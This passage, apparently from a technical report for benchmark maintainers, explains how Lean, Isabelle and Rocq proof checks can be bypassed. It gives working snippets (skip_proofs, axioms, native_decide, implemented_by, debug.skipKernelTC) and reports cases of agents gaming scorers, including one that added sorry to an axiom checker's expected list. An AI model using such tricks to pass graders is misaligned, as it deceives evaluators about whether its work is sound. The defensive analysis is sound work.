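| Setting `ISABELLE_BUILD_OPTIONS` | yes | yes |
| Build command, with `-o` | yes | yes |
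| `ROOT` file, for a whole session | yes | yes |
| `ROOT` file, for a block of theories | yes | yes |
| Inside a theory | yes, with `declare` | no declaration; only through ML code |

The last row matters most if the model supplies a single theory file. The older version of *Pure/skip_proof.ML* by Makarius declares `quick_and_dirty` as a configuration option, which is a setting that a theory can change as it goes along. A generated file can therefore turn it on and use `sorry` in a batch build that would otherwise reject it:

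```
declare [[quick_and_dirty = true]]

theorem target: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5"
  sorry
```

The 2024 version of that file no longer contains the declaration, but `quick_and_dirty` is still a configuration option. A scorer's owner can confirm this for the installed version by building the three lines above.

There is no such declaration for `skip_proofs`. Users could once turn it on inside a theory with the ML line `Toplevel.skip_proofs := true`. In January 2014 a user, Timothy Bourke, reported on the Isabelle mailing list that this had stopped working. It failed because the 2013 change had moved the variable out of the module `Toplevel`. Makarius replied that the developers were replacing such ML variables with official options, and recommended the `ROOT` file or the build command instead.

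For someone who controls the `ROOT` file, one extra line is enough:

```
session Submission = HOL +
  options [skip_proofs]
  theories
    Solution
```

With this file, `isabelle build` accepts every ordinary theorem in `Solution`, true or false.

It is less clear which setting applies if the build command includes `-o skip_proofs=false` and the `ROOT` file turns the option on. According to Isabelle's system manual of December 2025, `ISABELLE_BUILD_OPTIONS` provides defaults, and `-o` options are added to them in the order given. Isabelle applies a session's own options when it processes that session, and a block of theories adds its options to the session's. This suggests that a block's options override its session's, and that both override the command line. A `declare` inside a theory would take effect last, because Isabelle executes it after the other settings are in place.

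A scorer's owner can avoid the question by writing the `ROOT` file and discarding any that comes with a submission. This also prevents misuse of the `ROOT` option `condition`, which names environment variables that must have a value before Isabelle processes the theories that follow. If a submitted `ROOT` file names an unset variable, Isabelle skips those theories, and the build can succeed without checking anything.

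Reusing earlier results is also risky. Isabelle normally does not rebuild a session whose sources have not changed. The options file tags both switches as affecting a session's content, but Isabelle checks for changes to such options only if `build_thorough` is on, and it is off by default. If someone builds a session with `skip_proofs` and then builds it again without it, Isabelle may treat the first result as up to date and report success. The build option `-f` forces a fresh build of the session and everything it requires.

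A session can build on a parent session. According to the manual, the child does not inherit the parent's options, but it uses the parent's theorems as they are. If the parent skipped its proofs, a child with all options off still relies on unproved theorems, which keep their marks.

### Other ways to get a theorem without a proof

A theory can obtain unproved theorems without either option. The shortest way is an axiom:

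```
axiomatization where shortcut: "False"
```

A default batch build accepts this line. An axiom is not an oracle, so theorems that use it carry no mark, and `thm_oracles`, which lists a theorem's oracles, does not show it. In this respect, an axiom is harder to detect than `sorry`.

The theory can also declare its own oracle. In Urban's example, the declaration consists of the keyword `oracle`, a name and a short ML function, and the lemmas that rely on it end in `by iff_oracle`. If the function simply returns its input, the new oracle does exactly what `skip_proof` does but leaves a different name on the theorem, so a scorer that looks only for `skip_proof` would miss it. The oracle also doesn't depend on `quick_and_dirty`, because Isabelle applies that rule to the `sorry` command, not to oracles in general.

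Isabelle can also prove statements by native evaluation. The proof method `eval` translates a statement into ML, compiles and runs it, and, if the result is `true`, has an oracle assert the statement without a kernel proof. This is useful for calculations that would take too long using the kernel's rules. However, a theory can change how Isabelle translates a function into ML, and if the translation is wrong, `eval` can prove something false. Users who don't want to rely on an oracle can try `code_simp`, which works through the same equations by ordinary inference but is much slower.

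Finally, a theory can contain ML code, which Isabelle runs as soon as it reaches it. The type `thm` still prevents ordinary ML code from creating theorems without the kernel, but the code can call any available oracle, including `skip_proof`. The 2024 file by Makarius makes `cheat_tac` and a related function, `make_thm`, available to all ML code, and neither checks whether `quick_and_dirty` is on. ML code can therefore skip a proof, as `sorry` does, in a default batch build without causing an error. The exit status would not reveal this, but a check for oracles would, because the theorem still carries the mark.

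ML code in a theory can read and write files and start other programs, with the same permissions as the build. It may also be able to change the options of the running process, including `skip_proofs`. Many legitimate theories use ML to add new proof methods, but a proof of a benchmark theorem rarely needs it.

### Why people use the options

Both options save time while a development is still changing. Someone working on the last theory of a large project may have to load dozens of earlier ones first, and with `skip_proofs` Isabelle reads their definitions and statements without running the proofs. Use in the editor was one reason for the 2013 change, which also let users set `skip_proofs` there. With `quick_and_dirty`, several people can work on a project in parallel, because one can state a lemma with `sorry` in place of the proof and the others can build on it in the meantime.

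Bourke wanted to use `skip_proofs` to produce a paper from Isabelle theories more quickly. The build got faster but no longer generated the text. Makarius explained that document preparation needs the intermediate states of each proof, which do not exist if Isabelle skips the proof. He described the option as an ad hoc addition whose behaviour had never been well defined, and suggested using it only for theories that would not appear in the paper. Isabelle now runs the proofs whenever it produces a document.

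Neither option is meant for finished work. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed online collection of Isabelle developments, does not accept entries that use `sorry`.

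## Lean: unsafe and partial definitions, and the option that skips the kernel

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and its developers wrote the Lean compiler in Lean. Large programs contain functions whose termination programmers don't want to prove, and some need direct access to the computer's memory. Lean allows both through two markers, `partial` and `unsafe`. Neither marker is enough to prove a false theorem, although both resemble Rocq's switch for the guard check. The option closest to Rocq's flags is `debug.skipKernelTC`, which makes Lean accept declarations without the kernel's type check.

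### Partial functions

Ordinary recursive functions in Lean have to terminate for the same reason as in Rocq, as a 2024 post on the Lean blog, *Recursive definitions in Lean*, explains. An author who doesn't want to prove termination can write `partial` before the definition. Lean then treats the function in two ways. The compiler, which turns Lean code into a program that can run, gets the recursive code as written. The kernel gets an opaque constant, which is a name with a type whose value the kernel never looks up. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions*, a partial function must first pass four checks:

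1. Its type is well formed.
2. This type is a function type.
3. The result type is inhabited, meaning that it has at least one element. Lean looks for an instance of `Inhabited` or `Nonempty`, which supplies an element or a proof that one exists.
4. The body has the right type, on the assumption that the function already has its declared type.

The kernel then discards the body and keeps only the constant.

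The two looping functions from the section on Rocq show what the last two checks achieve. In Lean they look like this:

```
partial def f (n : Nat) : False := f n
partial def g (n : Nat) : Nat := g n + 1
```

Lean rejects `f`. The body has the right type, as in Rocq, but the third check fails because `False` has no elements. Declaring an instance for `False` would not help, because the instance would need a proof of `False`.

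Lean accepts `g` because the type of natural numbers is not empty. With Rocq's guard check off, `g` led to a contradiction because `g 0` unfolds to its own successor. Lean's kernel treats `g` as an unspecified function from natural numbers to natural numbers. It cannot unfold `g 0`, so the equation `g 0 = g 0 + 1` has no proof. Lean can prove that the two sides differ, because no natural number equals its own successor.

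A file can also declare an opaque constant directly with the keyword `opaque`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Definitions*, such a constant must have an inhabited type, so unlike an axiom, it cannot make the logic inconsistent.

A function that calls a `partial` function needs no marker of its own. Reddy (2024), in *Usage of partial functions in total function*, asked why, since the caller may not terminate either. Henrik Böving replied that the caller may well loop when it runs, but that nobody can prove this inside Lean, because the partial function is opaque. Its result does not help prove `False` either, because the result type must be inhabited.

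This arrangement lets users prove things about functions that call a partial function. The manual's example is a partial function `nextPrime`, which tests one number after another until it finds a prime. It always terminates, because there are infinitely many primes, but turning this into a termination proof takes some work. Two other functions call `nextPrime` and build the sentence "The next prime is ..." in different ways. Lean can prove they are equal whatever `nextPrime` returns, because both call it on the same input.

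### Unsafe definitions

The marker `unsafe` removes more restrictions. An unsafe definition can recurse without limit, and its type does not have to be inhabited. It can test whether two values are the same object in memory, and it can perform input and output inside a function that appears to have no side effects. It can also call `unsafeCast`, which treats a value of one type as a value of any other. According to its documentation in the Lean Language Reference, this is logically unsound because one could cast `True` to `False`.

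The marker also works on data types, where it turns off the positivity check. Lean will accept an unsafe version of the type `bad` from the section on Rocq, whose constructor takes a function from `bad` to `False`. *Unsafe declarations*, a short guide to how Lean's checker treats such code, describes a legitimate use. The developers of Aesop, a library that searches for proofs automatically, used the marker to define a group of data types that refer to one another in a way the kernel does not permit. The kernel still checks every proof that Aesop finds, so Aesop's users don't have to trust those types.

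Lean prevents unsafe definitions from affecting theorems with a simple rule. Any declaration that refers to an unsafe definition must itself be unsafe, and a theorem cannot be unsafe. For example:

```
unsafe def f (n : Nat) : False := f n

theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := (f 0).elim
```

Lean accepts the first line, but the kernel rejects the theorem because it refers to `f`.

A file could replace the second line with `unsafe def target : 2 + 2 = 5 := (f 0).elim`, which obeys the rule. The result has the right name and type, but it is an unsafe definition, not a theorem. A scorer that compares only names and types would wrongly accept it, so the scorer also has to check the kind of declaration.

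Neither marker is therefore enough to prove a false theorem by itself. A scorer that checks only theorems and forbids native evaluation need not reject a file for containing the word `partial` or `unsafe`. For example, a proof may use a custom tactic, and authors often write parts of their tactics as partial functions.

### Programs that never return

Partial functions matter more when the benchmark asks for a program as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to write a function `answer` that returns a number larger than its input, and to prove that it does. The type `{m : Nat // n < m}` contains the numbers `m` larger than `n`, each together with a proof that it is larger. A submission could read:

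```
instance (n : Nat) : Nonempty {m : Nat // n < m} :=
  ⟨⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_succ_self n⟩⟩

partial def bigger (n : Nat) : {m : Nat // n < m} :=
  bigger n

def answer (n : Nat) : Nat := (bigger n).val

theorem answer_spec (n : Nat) : n < answer n :=
  (bigger n).property
```

The instance shows that a suitable number exists, so Lean accepts `bigger`, which only calls itself. Any element of its result type comes with a proof that it is larger than `n`, and the theorem uses that proof. The theorem is sound and its proof depends on no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, but `answer 3` never returns.

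Returning `n + 1` would have been just as easy here. In harder tasks, proving that an answer exists can be much easier than computing it. For example, a classical proof can show, without giving any moves, that one player in a finite game without draws has a winning strategy. A model could prove that an answer exists, add a function that loops, and leave out the algorithm the task was meant to test.

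Running the program on a few inputs with a time limit would expose this. A scorer can also reject partial definitions, and the checking tool SafeVerify has an option for this.

### Replacement code

A compiled Lean program does not always run the definition that the kernel checked. The attribute `implemented_by` makes the compiler use another function in place of the one it is attached to, and the replacement may be unsafe. The attribute `extern` does the same with a function written in C. Lean implements `partial` in a similar way. It creates an opaque constant and an unsafe definition that contains the recursive code, then makes the compiler use the unsafe definition in place of the constant.

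Replacements are mostly used to make programs faster. The Lean Language Reference describes a function that converts a list of bounded numbers into a list of ordinary ones. The kernel's version converts each number in turn. In a running program, the two kinds of number look the same in memory, so the replacement returns the list unchanged. Users can still prove that the conversion preserves the list's length, because the proof refers to the kernel's version.

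Lean cannot prove that the original and the replacement agree. If they don't, theorems about the function remain true of the kernel's version but may be false of the program that runs. For example, a submission could contain a correct sorting function, a proof that it sorts, and a replacement for it that returns its input unchanged. The theorem would pass every logical check even though the compiled program doesn't sort.

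### Proof by native evaluation

The replacements become a problem for the logic itself when a proof relies on compiled code. Lean has a tactic called `decide` for statements that a calculation can settle. It finds a procedure that returns true or false for the statement and evaluates it according to the rules of the logic. This can be slow. The tactic `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, compiles the procedure and runs it as an ordinary program:

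```
theorem total : (List.range 100000).sum = 4999950000 := by
  native_decide
```

This theorem states that the numbers from 0 to 99,999 add up to 4,999,950,000. The program computes the sum and compares it with the stated result, and Lean accepts the answer without giving the kernel a proof of the individual additions.

The user therefore has to trust the compiler and every replacement that the program uses. If a file defines a constant as `false` and attaches a replacement that returns `true`, native evaluation proves that the constant equals `true` and the kernel proves that it equals `false`. This contradiction doesn't require a bug, because the attribute works as documented.

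Libraries written in good faith can contain mismatches too. Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, asked for other ways to reach a contradiction, and several people contributed examples that needed no new replacement because they relied on faults in Lean's own code. Rute thought that faulty replacements were the most likely cases in practice, and noted that the developers fix these as soon as someone finds them. In the same discussion, the Lean developer Cameron Zwarich proposed fixing the bugs that people are likely to meet when training models by reinforcement learning on Mathlib before those that would probably come up only in deliberate attacks.

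Meiburg (2025), in *idea*, proposed an option for `native_decide` that would forbid replacements, partly because some mathematicians do not accept proofs that use the tactic. Eric Wieser objected that a ban would rule out even the addition of natural numbers, which in compiled programs relies on a fast arithmetic library written in C. Forbidding only `implemented_by` would not work either, since a file can get the same effect with `extern`.

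Mario Carneiro, who also took part, suggested listing the replacements that a proof uses, so that a reader could allow the ones used for ordinary arithmetic, but said that no separate tool could produce this list afterwards. The compiler can also replace a function using a proved equation, and the compiled code does not show which equations it used or which axioms their proofs needed. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss 2025), Carneiro called the compiler "unsound by design" for these reasons, and said that the remedy could be as simple as restricting the replacements and tracking those axioms.

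### Native evaluation of partial functions

Native evaluation can also run a partial function, which the kernel cannot unfold. Olšák (2025), in *possible semantics for partial functions*, used this to define a natural number that appears to be infinitely large. The construction starts from a data type for numbers in which each element is either zero or the successor of another element, which the program computes only when needed. A partial function then returns an element that is its own successor, and Olšák converts this element to an ordinary natural number called `big`.

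`native_decide` proves that `big` is greater than 1,000 by running a comparison that takes about 1,000 steps and returns true. The same works for any other written-out number, given enough time and memory. Yet one can also prove in Lean that no natural number is larger than all the others.

The two facts do not contradict each other, because each run shows only that `big` is greater than one particular number, and a proof can contain only finitely many runs. For any given proof, `big` could be an ordinary number that is large enough. Kevin Buzzard said in the discussion that partial functions and native evaluation together prove `False`. Olšák answered that the known contradictions come from dishonest replacements, not from partial functions. Carneiro had tried for a while to derive a contradiction from `big` and failed, though this does not prove that it's impossible.

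The same discussion contains a simpler example. James E Hanson noted that `native_decide` can prove that Lean is not running on Windows, but only on a computer without Windows. With native evaluation, unlike ordinary proof, a theorem may therefore be provable on one machine but not on another.

### The axioms that native evaluation leaves

Lean records native evaluation as an axiom, and the form of this record changed in 2026. Up to version 4.28, the main sign was an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. The proof worked as follows:

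1. The tactic turned the statement into a calculation with the result true or false.
2. It built a proof from the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which says that the calculation has the value the compiled program returns.
3. When the kernel checked this proof, it called the compiled program and accepted the result.

The statement of `Lean.trustCompiler` is just `True`, which can be proved without an axiom. Hanson compared the axiom to a flag, since it matters only as a sign that the kernel is relying on the compiler.

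Breitner (2026) announced the change in February in *Heads up*. The tactic itself now runs the program. If the result is true, the tactic adds that fact as an axiom, which the kernel treats like any other. Breitner's example uses `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about binary numbers of fixed length. It calls an external solver and then runs compiled code to verify the solver's answer. Besides the three standard axioms, the example theorem's axiom list used to contain `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. It now contains `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` instead, and a user can click on this name to find the tactic that added it.

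According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, each native computation now adds one axiom. A theorem whose proof uses `native_decide` ten times can therefore depend on ten extra axioms. This rule took effect in version 4.29, and the old mechanism is due to be removed eventually.

The change can break a scorer that rejects particular axioms by name. A scorer that looks only for `Lean.trustCompiler` will reject native evaluation on version 4.28 but accept it on version 4.29. A scorer that permits only the three standard axioms and rejects all others works on both.

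Some scorer developers may want to permit native evaluation in a trusted tactic such as `bv_decide`. Axiom Math's service for checking Lean proofs has a setting, off by default, for the axioms that `bv_decide` generates. Recognising these axioms by name pattern is risky, because a file could presumably declare its own axiom with a similar name.

On versions with the older axioms, a scorer that wants to exclude native evaluation should permit neither `Lean.trustCompiler` nor `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, noticed that a daily check of Mathlib by Nanoda, a separate checker, permitted `Lean.trustCompiler` but not `Lean.ofReduceBool`. He reasoned that the check would still catch a proof by `native_decide`. But a file can also call the underlying function, `Lean.reduceBool`, directly. *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*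 (Hanson, 2026) contains a theorem about that function that depends on `Lean.trustCompiler` but not on `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

### The option that skips the kernel

The option `debug.skipKernelTC` turns off the kernel's type check ("TC") for new declarations. The line `set_option debug.skipKernelTC true` applies it to everything that follows, and adding `in` at the end of the line limits it to the next declaration.

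The option dates from 2024 and helps users find out why a proof is slow. RexWang (2025), in *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, reported a proof that took a few seconds on older versions and about 84 seconds from version 4.22.0 on. With the option set, the proof finished immediately, so the kernel's check was causing the delay. In the report, Thomas Zhu warns that the option can produce false positives and that users should avoid it in practice.

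With the option on, the elaborator still interprets the statement, and tactics still have to produce a proof term. Proving `2 + 2 = 5` with `simp` therefore still fails in Lean, although Isabelle accepts it under `skip_proofs`.

The option does not make Lean accept a looping function either, because the elaborator, not the kernel, checks termination. Lean rejects `def f (n : Nat) : False := f n` with or without the option, whereas one flag is enough to make Rocq accept the same function.

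With the option on, the kernel no longer rejects wrong proof terms from faulty tactics, so Lean stores the theorem anyway. In the discussion that Rute started, Robin Arnez showed that an ordinary tactic can produce such a term. In his example, `simp` produces an invalid proof of a statement that is too general to be true, and a proof of `False` follows a few lines later without any native evaluation.

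A Lean file can define its own tactics, so a submission does not have to rely on a bug. Such a tactic can offer any term as a proof, and with the option on, nothing compares the term with the statement. The kernel's check also includes the rule that keeps unsafe definitions out of theorems, so that rule presumably no longer applies.

Each of Rocq's flags turns off one check and leaves the rest of the kernel's type checking in place. Lean has no switches this specific. In an October 2025 thread on the Lean community's chat forum, a user asked for a way to turn off the universe check throughout a file and learned that there is none. The closest equivalent to turning off the positivity check is to declare a data type unsafe, but theorems cannot use unsafe types.

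### What the option leaves behind

According to Lean's programming documentation, the kernel's code for adding a declaration reads `debug.skipKernelTC` from the current options. Lean does not store this setting with the declaration. Documentation published by FormalizedFormalLogic, a project on formal logic in Lean, lists what Lean stores with a definition: its name, type and value, hints about when to unfold it, a safety label (safe, unsafe or partial), and the names of any definitions in the same recursive group. None of these fields records whether the kernel checked the value.

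The option adds no axiom either, so `#print axioms` gives the same list as for a valid proof. A file can set the option for one false helper lemma, then use that lemma to prove the benchmark's theorem with the kernel switched on. The kernel accepts the second proof because it relies only on the lemma's statement and does not check the lemma again, so the build succeeds.

However, the compiled file still contains the wrong proof term, so a separate checker such as `lean4checker` can find it. Otherwise, the only evidence is in the source text.

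### Proofs replaced by sorry

Lean's placeholder `sorry` uses the axiom `sorryAx`, which supplies an element of any type and therefore a proof of any statement. The debugging option `debug.proofAsSorry` automatically replaces the proofs of theorems with `sorry`, and `debug.byAsSorry` does the same to tactic proofs wherever they occur. These options are Lean's nearest equivalent to Isabelle's `skip_proofs`. The resulting theorems depend on `sorryAx` even if the proofs in the file were valid.

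The warning that Lean normally gives for `sorry` is a less reliable sign of it than the axiom `sorryAx`. According to Lean's documentation, the warning appears only if the option `warn.sorry` is on, and a file can turn this option off. A scorer that requires a build without warnings would then miss the placeholder, but `sorryAx` would still be in the axiom list.

The axiom can also appear when the file contains no `sorry`. If a tactic fails, Lean reports an error and fills the gap with `sorryAx` so it can continue with the rest of the file. In Hanson's example with `Lean.reduceBool`, the proof was only `rfl`, the usual proof that two sides of an equation are equal by computation, but Lean still stored a `sorry`. As with Isabelle's `skip_proof`, searching the text for the placeholder does not replace checking what the theorem depends on.

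### Where the three assistants record a weakened check

The three assistants leave different evidence when a file avoids part of the checking:

| Assistant | What the file does | What the assistant records |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | Turns off the guard, positivity or universe check | The setting, with each declaration it applied to |
| Isabelle | Uses `sorry`, `skip_proofs` or another oracle | The oracle's name, on the theorem and everything derived from it |
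| Lean | Uses `sorry` or an option that inserts it | The axiom `sorryAx` |
| Lean | Uses native evaluation | `Lean.trustCompiler`, usually with `Lean.ofReduceBool`, up to version 4.28; one axiom per computation since 4.29 |
| Lean | Sets `debug.skipKernelTC` | Nothing |

In Rocq, a program has to follow a theorem's dependencies to find the setting. Lean's `#print axioms` likewise collects axioms by going through everything the theorem uses. Isabelle instead passes the oracle's name on to each new theorem derived from it, so the scorer can read the name from the theorem itself.

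The assistants also differ in what a scorer can do if the record is missing or it doesn't trust it. Lean doesn't record that a kernel check was skipped, but it stores the proof, so another program can check it later. Isabelle records the skipped check but by default doesn't store the proof, so a scorer that doubts the record has to rebuild the theory under its own settings. Rocq stores both the proof and the setting, but its separate checker doesn't repeat a check that the file turned off.

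## The view that a filter on the source text is enough

A source filter searches a submitted file for listed words and rejects the file if it finds one. A list for Rocq might contain `Unset` and `bypass_check`, one for Isabelle `quick_and_dirty`, and one for Lean `unsafe` and `set_option`. The reasoning is that a file has to name a switch to use it, so a file without any of the names cannot have turned off a check.

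### Advantages of a filter

A text search takes a fraction of a second and needs no proof assistant. It can also run before any submitted code does, which matters because Isabelle and Lean both execute code from a file while they build it. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) describes text filters that run before the library's Lean build, although they check only the authors' own files.

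A filter can also give a clear reason for rejecting a file. In SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, programs compete to prove or refute implications between algebraic laws in Lean. The judge returns `incomplete_proof` if a submission uses a placeholder or a banned axiom, and `incorrect` if Lean rejects the proof. The competing program can use this result in its next attempt.

The strongest argument for a filter is that some markers are easy to find in the source but hard to find after compilation. According to SafeVerify's documentation, these include `implemented_by` and `extern`, which replace the code that runs, and `noncomputable`, which marks a definition that Lean cannot turn into a program. Because SafeVerify works on compiled files, its documentation suggests scanning the source for these words when the task requires it. The option `debug.skipKernelTC` is similar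 because Lean keeps no record of it.

*Vero* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents write and verify software repositories in Lean. One task was to compute the length of the shortest path through a graph. A submission defined the function as whatever length the specification accepts, which made the proof trivial but gave no way to compute the answer. It then used `implemented_by` to attach an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. The compiled program agreed with the reference on all 20,440 generated graphs, but the proof did not cover the algorithm that ran. Neither an axiom list nor a test of the program would have exposed this. The grader now rejects `implemented_by` in code that an agent has edited.

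### Word lists in use

In February 2026, Hatfield announced a Lean benchmark of 297 unsolved conjectures from a collection that Google DeepMind has formalised (*zero-trust AI benchmark*, 2026). The scorer bans 19 tokens, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`, treats compiler warnings as errors, and prints the axioms that each theorem depends on.

Only one proof had passed. Gemini 3 Flash produced it in 178 seconds for an entry called Green's Problem 24. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the formal statement was a trivial upper bound already in the literature, and that the collection had wrongly labelled it as open. Hatfield promised to remove the problem. He also conceded that the first version should not have been called "zero-trust", because it would not detect a file that redefined a term or changed the statement.

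The lists of banned words differ considerably between scorers. *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks for Lean, rejects any proof that contains words such as `axiom`, `opaque`, `unsafe` or `unsound`. It then uses text checks to confirm that the problem's definitions and lemma statements appear unchanged and in the right order, and that the main theorem matches. Lean checks the proof only after that. The SAIR Foundation judge bans nine tokens, including `run_tac`, which runs a program in the middle of a proof, but not `opaque` or `unsafe`.

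For Isabelle, the organisers of a contest added a word list after their colleagues had broken the judge. *Competitive Proving for Fun* (Haslbeck and Wimmer, 2019) describes a system in which the organisers write one file of definitions and another that checks the result, and the competitor submits a third with the proofs. The organisers tested it on the Isabelle group in Munich, whose members got it to accept a proof of `False` in several ways. One was to turn off a check on circular definitions. Another was to give Isabelle's code generator a wrong translation and then prove `False` by native evaluation.

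Haslbeck and Wimmer responded with a list of banned keywords that add axioms, run ML code or change the code generator. The public rules of Proving for Fun, the contest site that grew out of this work, list only a ten-second time limit and a ban on unfinished proofs and extra axioms, with `sorry` and `axiomatization` as examples.

The simplest trick was to define a new constant called `False` and make it equal to `True`, so that the organisers' check referred to the new constant. The word list could not stop this, because definitions are an ordinary part of a proof file and contain no suspicious word to ban. Haslbeck and Wimmer instead had Isabelle save its state after loading the organisers' definitions, then read the final statement in that saved state.

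Haslbeck and Wimmer also remarked that Isabelle's record of oracles is a more reliable way to find `sorry` than a text search. Makarius called the remark unfounded and said that neither the documentation nor the implementation supports it. Haslbeck and Wimmer seem to be right at least about the weakness of text searches, because a theorem can depend on the oracle `skip_proof` even if the word `sorry` appears nowhere in the file (see the section on Isabelle).

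### Harmless matches

A word list also rejects sound proofs. A listed word may appear in a comment, such as "this avoids an axiom", or inside a longer name, or it may have harmless uses. Many Rocq files based on the Mathematical Components library begin with `Unset Strict Implicit`, which only affects how users write arguments. Lean proofs often contain `set_option maxHeartbeats`, which gives a slow proof more time. `opaque` cannot make Lean's logic inconsistent, so FATE's ban on it rejects some sound proofs and protects only against another kind of misuse.

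Longer patterns reduce these errors but make it easier to miss something. A scorer could search for `Unset Guard Checking` instead of `Unset`, for example. But according to the Rocq Prover manual, Rocq treats line breaks and comments like spaces, so it should read the following as the same command:

```
Unset Guard (* temporary *)
  Checking.
```

Removing comments first helps with both problems, and the finance library does this before its text search. This is harder than it looks in Rocq, because comments can contain other comments and Rocq recognises quoted strings inside them. If the filter ends a comment at a different point than Rocq does, it searches a different text from the one Rocq runs.

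The SAIR Foundation's tests give some idea of the work involved. Twenty-four check whether the judge's nine-word list distinguishes whole words from parts of words. Another 79 cover both attempts to get round the judge and sound proofs that it had previously rejected by mistake.

A scorer can avoid some of these errors by examining declarations instead of words. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service whose verification tool rejects any declaration that Lean has marked as unsafe, but does not reject a lemma just because its name contains "unsafe". The service also has a repair tool that tries to replace constructs such as `native_decide` with ones that the verifier accepts, so a rejected file may still be usable. However, examining declarations requires Lean to process the file first, and it works only for markers that Lean keeps.

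### Settings from other files

A switch can affect a proof without appearing in the proof file. According to the Rocq Prover manual, a `Set` or `Unset` command with the `global` attribute also takes effect in any file that loads its file with `Require`. The manual discourages this and recommends the command-line arguments `-set` and `-unset` for project-wide settings, but a submitted build file can contain those too. Unless a test on the installed version shows otherwise, a scorer's owner should assume that both routes can switch off the guard, positivity and universe checks. Isabelle's `ROOT` file offers a similar route.

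An agent may even edit the scorer. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports on a large Lean project that combined source scans with a check of each main theorem's axioms. In May 2026 one theorem depended on an unfinished lemma, so the axiom check failed. An agent assigned to repair the project added `sorry` to the check's list of expected axioms. An audit detected the change fourteen minutes later, and a later commit restored the list and proved the lemma. A filter that scanned only the proof files would have missed the agent's edit.

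As with plugins and `ROOT` files, the remedy is to accept a single file and discard everything else. This is reasonable for a benchmark of separate theorems, but it rules out tasks where the model must organise a whole project.

### Grammars that a file can extend

The most serious objection is that a file can change the grammar of the text that follows. According to the Rocq Prover manual, notations and plugins can extend Rocq's grammar while it runs. The manual says an external program that properly parses Rocq documents would be "extremely difficult" to create, and advises developers to let Rocq do the parsing.

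A word filter does not need a full parser, but it relies on a fixed connection between words and their effects. In Lean, a macro or a small program in the file can generate a construct whose name never appears as such in the text, and a familiar word can acquire a new meaning. Rute's list of known ways to get round a Lean check includes programs that change how keywords behave and local declarations that change what the notation in a theorem means.

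Isabelle's syntax is extensible too, and even its built-in vocabulary is hard to list. Merz needed the reserved words for a tool that generates Isabelle files, and wrote to the mailing list because the manual's list "comes close but is not complete".

Following the Rocq manual's advice would give the scorer the right parse, but the filter would lose one of its main advantages, which is that it can check a file without running it. An earlier line can change how Rocq parses a later one, so Rocq has to execute the first fifty lines of a file before it can parse the fifty-first. The same is true of Lean, so in either system the scorer has to run most of a file to get an exact parse of it.

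The dispute came up in November 2024, when *Code with Proofs* (GasStationManager, 2024) presented a website that checks submitted Lean programs and their proofs. GasStationManager planned to ban `implemented_by` by scanning the text. Kim Morrison, one of the people behind `lean4checker`, replied that such a scan would be easy to subvert. SafeVerify's documentation still recommends the scan. Both positions make sense, because a determined author can avoid the scan, but it will still find the marker when an author uses it openly, as in the case *Vero* reports.

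### Warnings as errors

Hatfield's scorer also rejects any file that produces a warning, which covers some cases that a word list misses. For example, Lean's warning about `sorry` depends on the finished declaration, so it appears even if a macro inserted the `sorry`.

The drawback is that most warnings have nothing to do with soundness. Lean warns about unused variables and outdated lemma names, for example, and a correct proof that contains either would fail. A new library version can add such warnings, so a proof that once passed may later fail.

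A file can also change which warnings appear. In Lean, it can turn off the warning for `sorry`. In Rocq, the command `Set Warnings` changes the settings for what follows, and the `warnings` attribute changes them for a single command. A scorer that relies on warnings therefore has to ban these settings too, and that ban has the same problems as the word list.

### Lists of permitted constructs

A scorer could instead list what a file may contain and reject everything else. This protects against switches the owner doesn't know about, including any that a future version adds.

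It also offers a way round the problem of changing grammars. If the list excludes notations, macros, plugins and everything else that extends the syntax, the grammar stays the same throughout the file, apart from what the permitted libraries add. In principle, a parser can then check each command before the assistant executes it, and stop at the first one that is not on the list.

A parser that accepts only listed constructs takes considerable work to build, and someone has to update it for each version of the assistant and its libraries. Models that have learned from ordinary proof files will use constructs that the list omits, so the parser will reject many sound proofs until its owner extends the list. Some existing scorers restrict only imports this way, which is much easier. The SAIR Foundation judge, for instance, makes only its own modules and Mathlib available.

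A list of permitted constructs can still let through a misleading use of one of them. *Vero* describes a one-line instance, an ordinary Lean declaration that can define `≤` for a given type. If the instance makes every comparison true, specifications that use `≤` become trivial. The line contains no unusual keyword and adds no axiom. A list could exclude all instances, but many honest programs need them.

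### Accepting only a proof

The most restrictive format lets the model submit only a proof, which the scorer places under its own header. The header contains the imports, definitions and theorem statement, so the submission cannot change how the proof assistant reads any of them. The submission also cannot include switches that must come before the statement.

This works only if the submission is a single proof. In Rocq and Isabelle, a proof is a series of commands, so text pasted under the header could finish the proof early and continue with any other commands. Lean text can do much the same by starting a new declaration. On GasStationManager's site, users submitted the part that follows a given function or theorem signature, and the site initially checked for little more than warnings about `sorry`. Kevin Buzzard and Eric Wieser both broke it within a day of the announcement. Another user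 suggested checking that each submission was a single term, but Wieser thought it better to inspect the compiled result.

*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter. The benchmark has 2,284 problems about cryptographic code in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose proofs are expressions in the programming language OCaml. Before evaluating a submission, the scorer runs OCaml's own parser and requires exactly one valid expression. This prevents an attack that the paper compares to SQL injection, in which text entered as data is run as a database command. Because a single expression can still call a function that adds an axiom, the benchmark also compares the system's list of axioms before and after the proof.

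Lean has the same limitation. A tactic proof can contain `run_tac`, which executes a program, and can set options for part of the proof. Accepting only a proof reduces what a word list has to cover, but the scorer still needs another check on the result.

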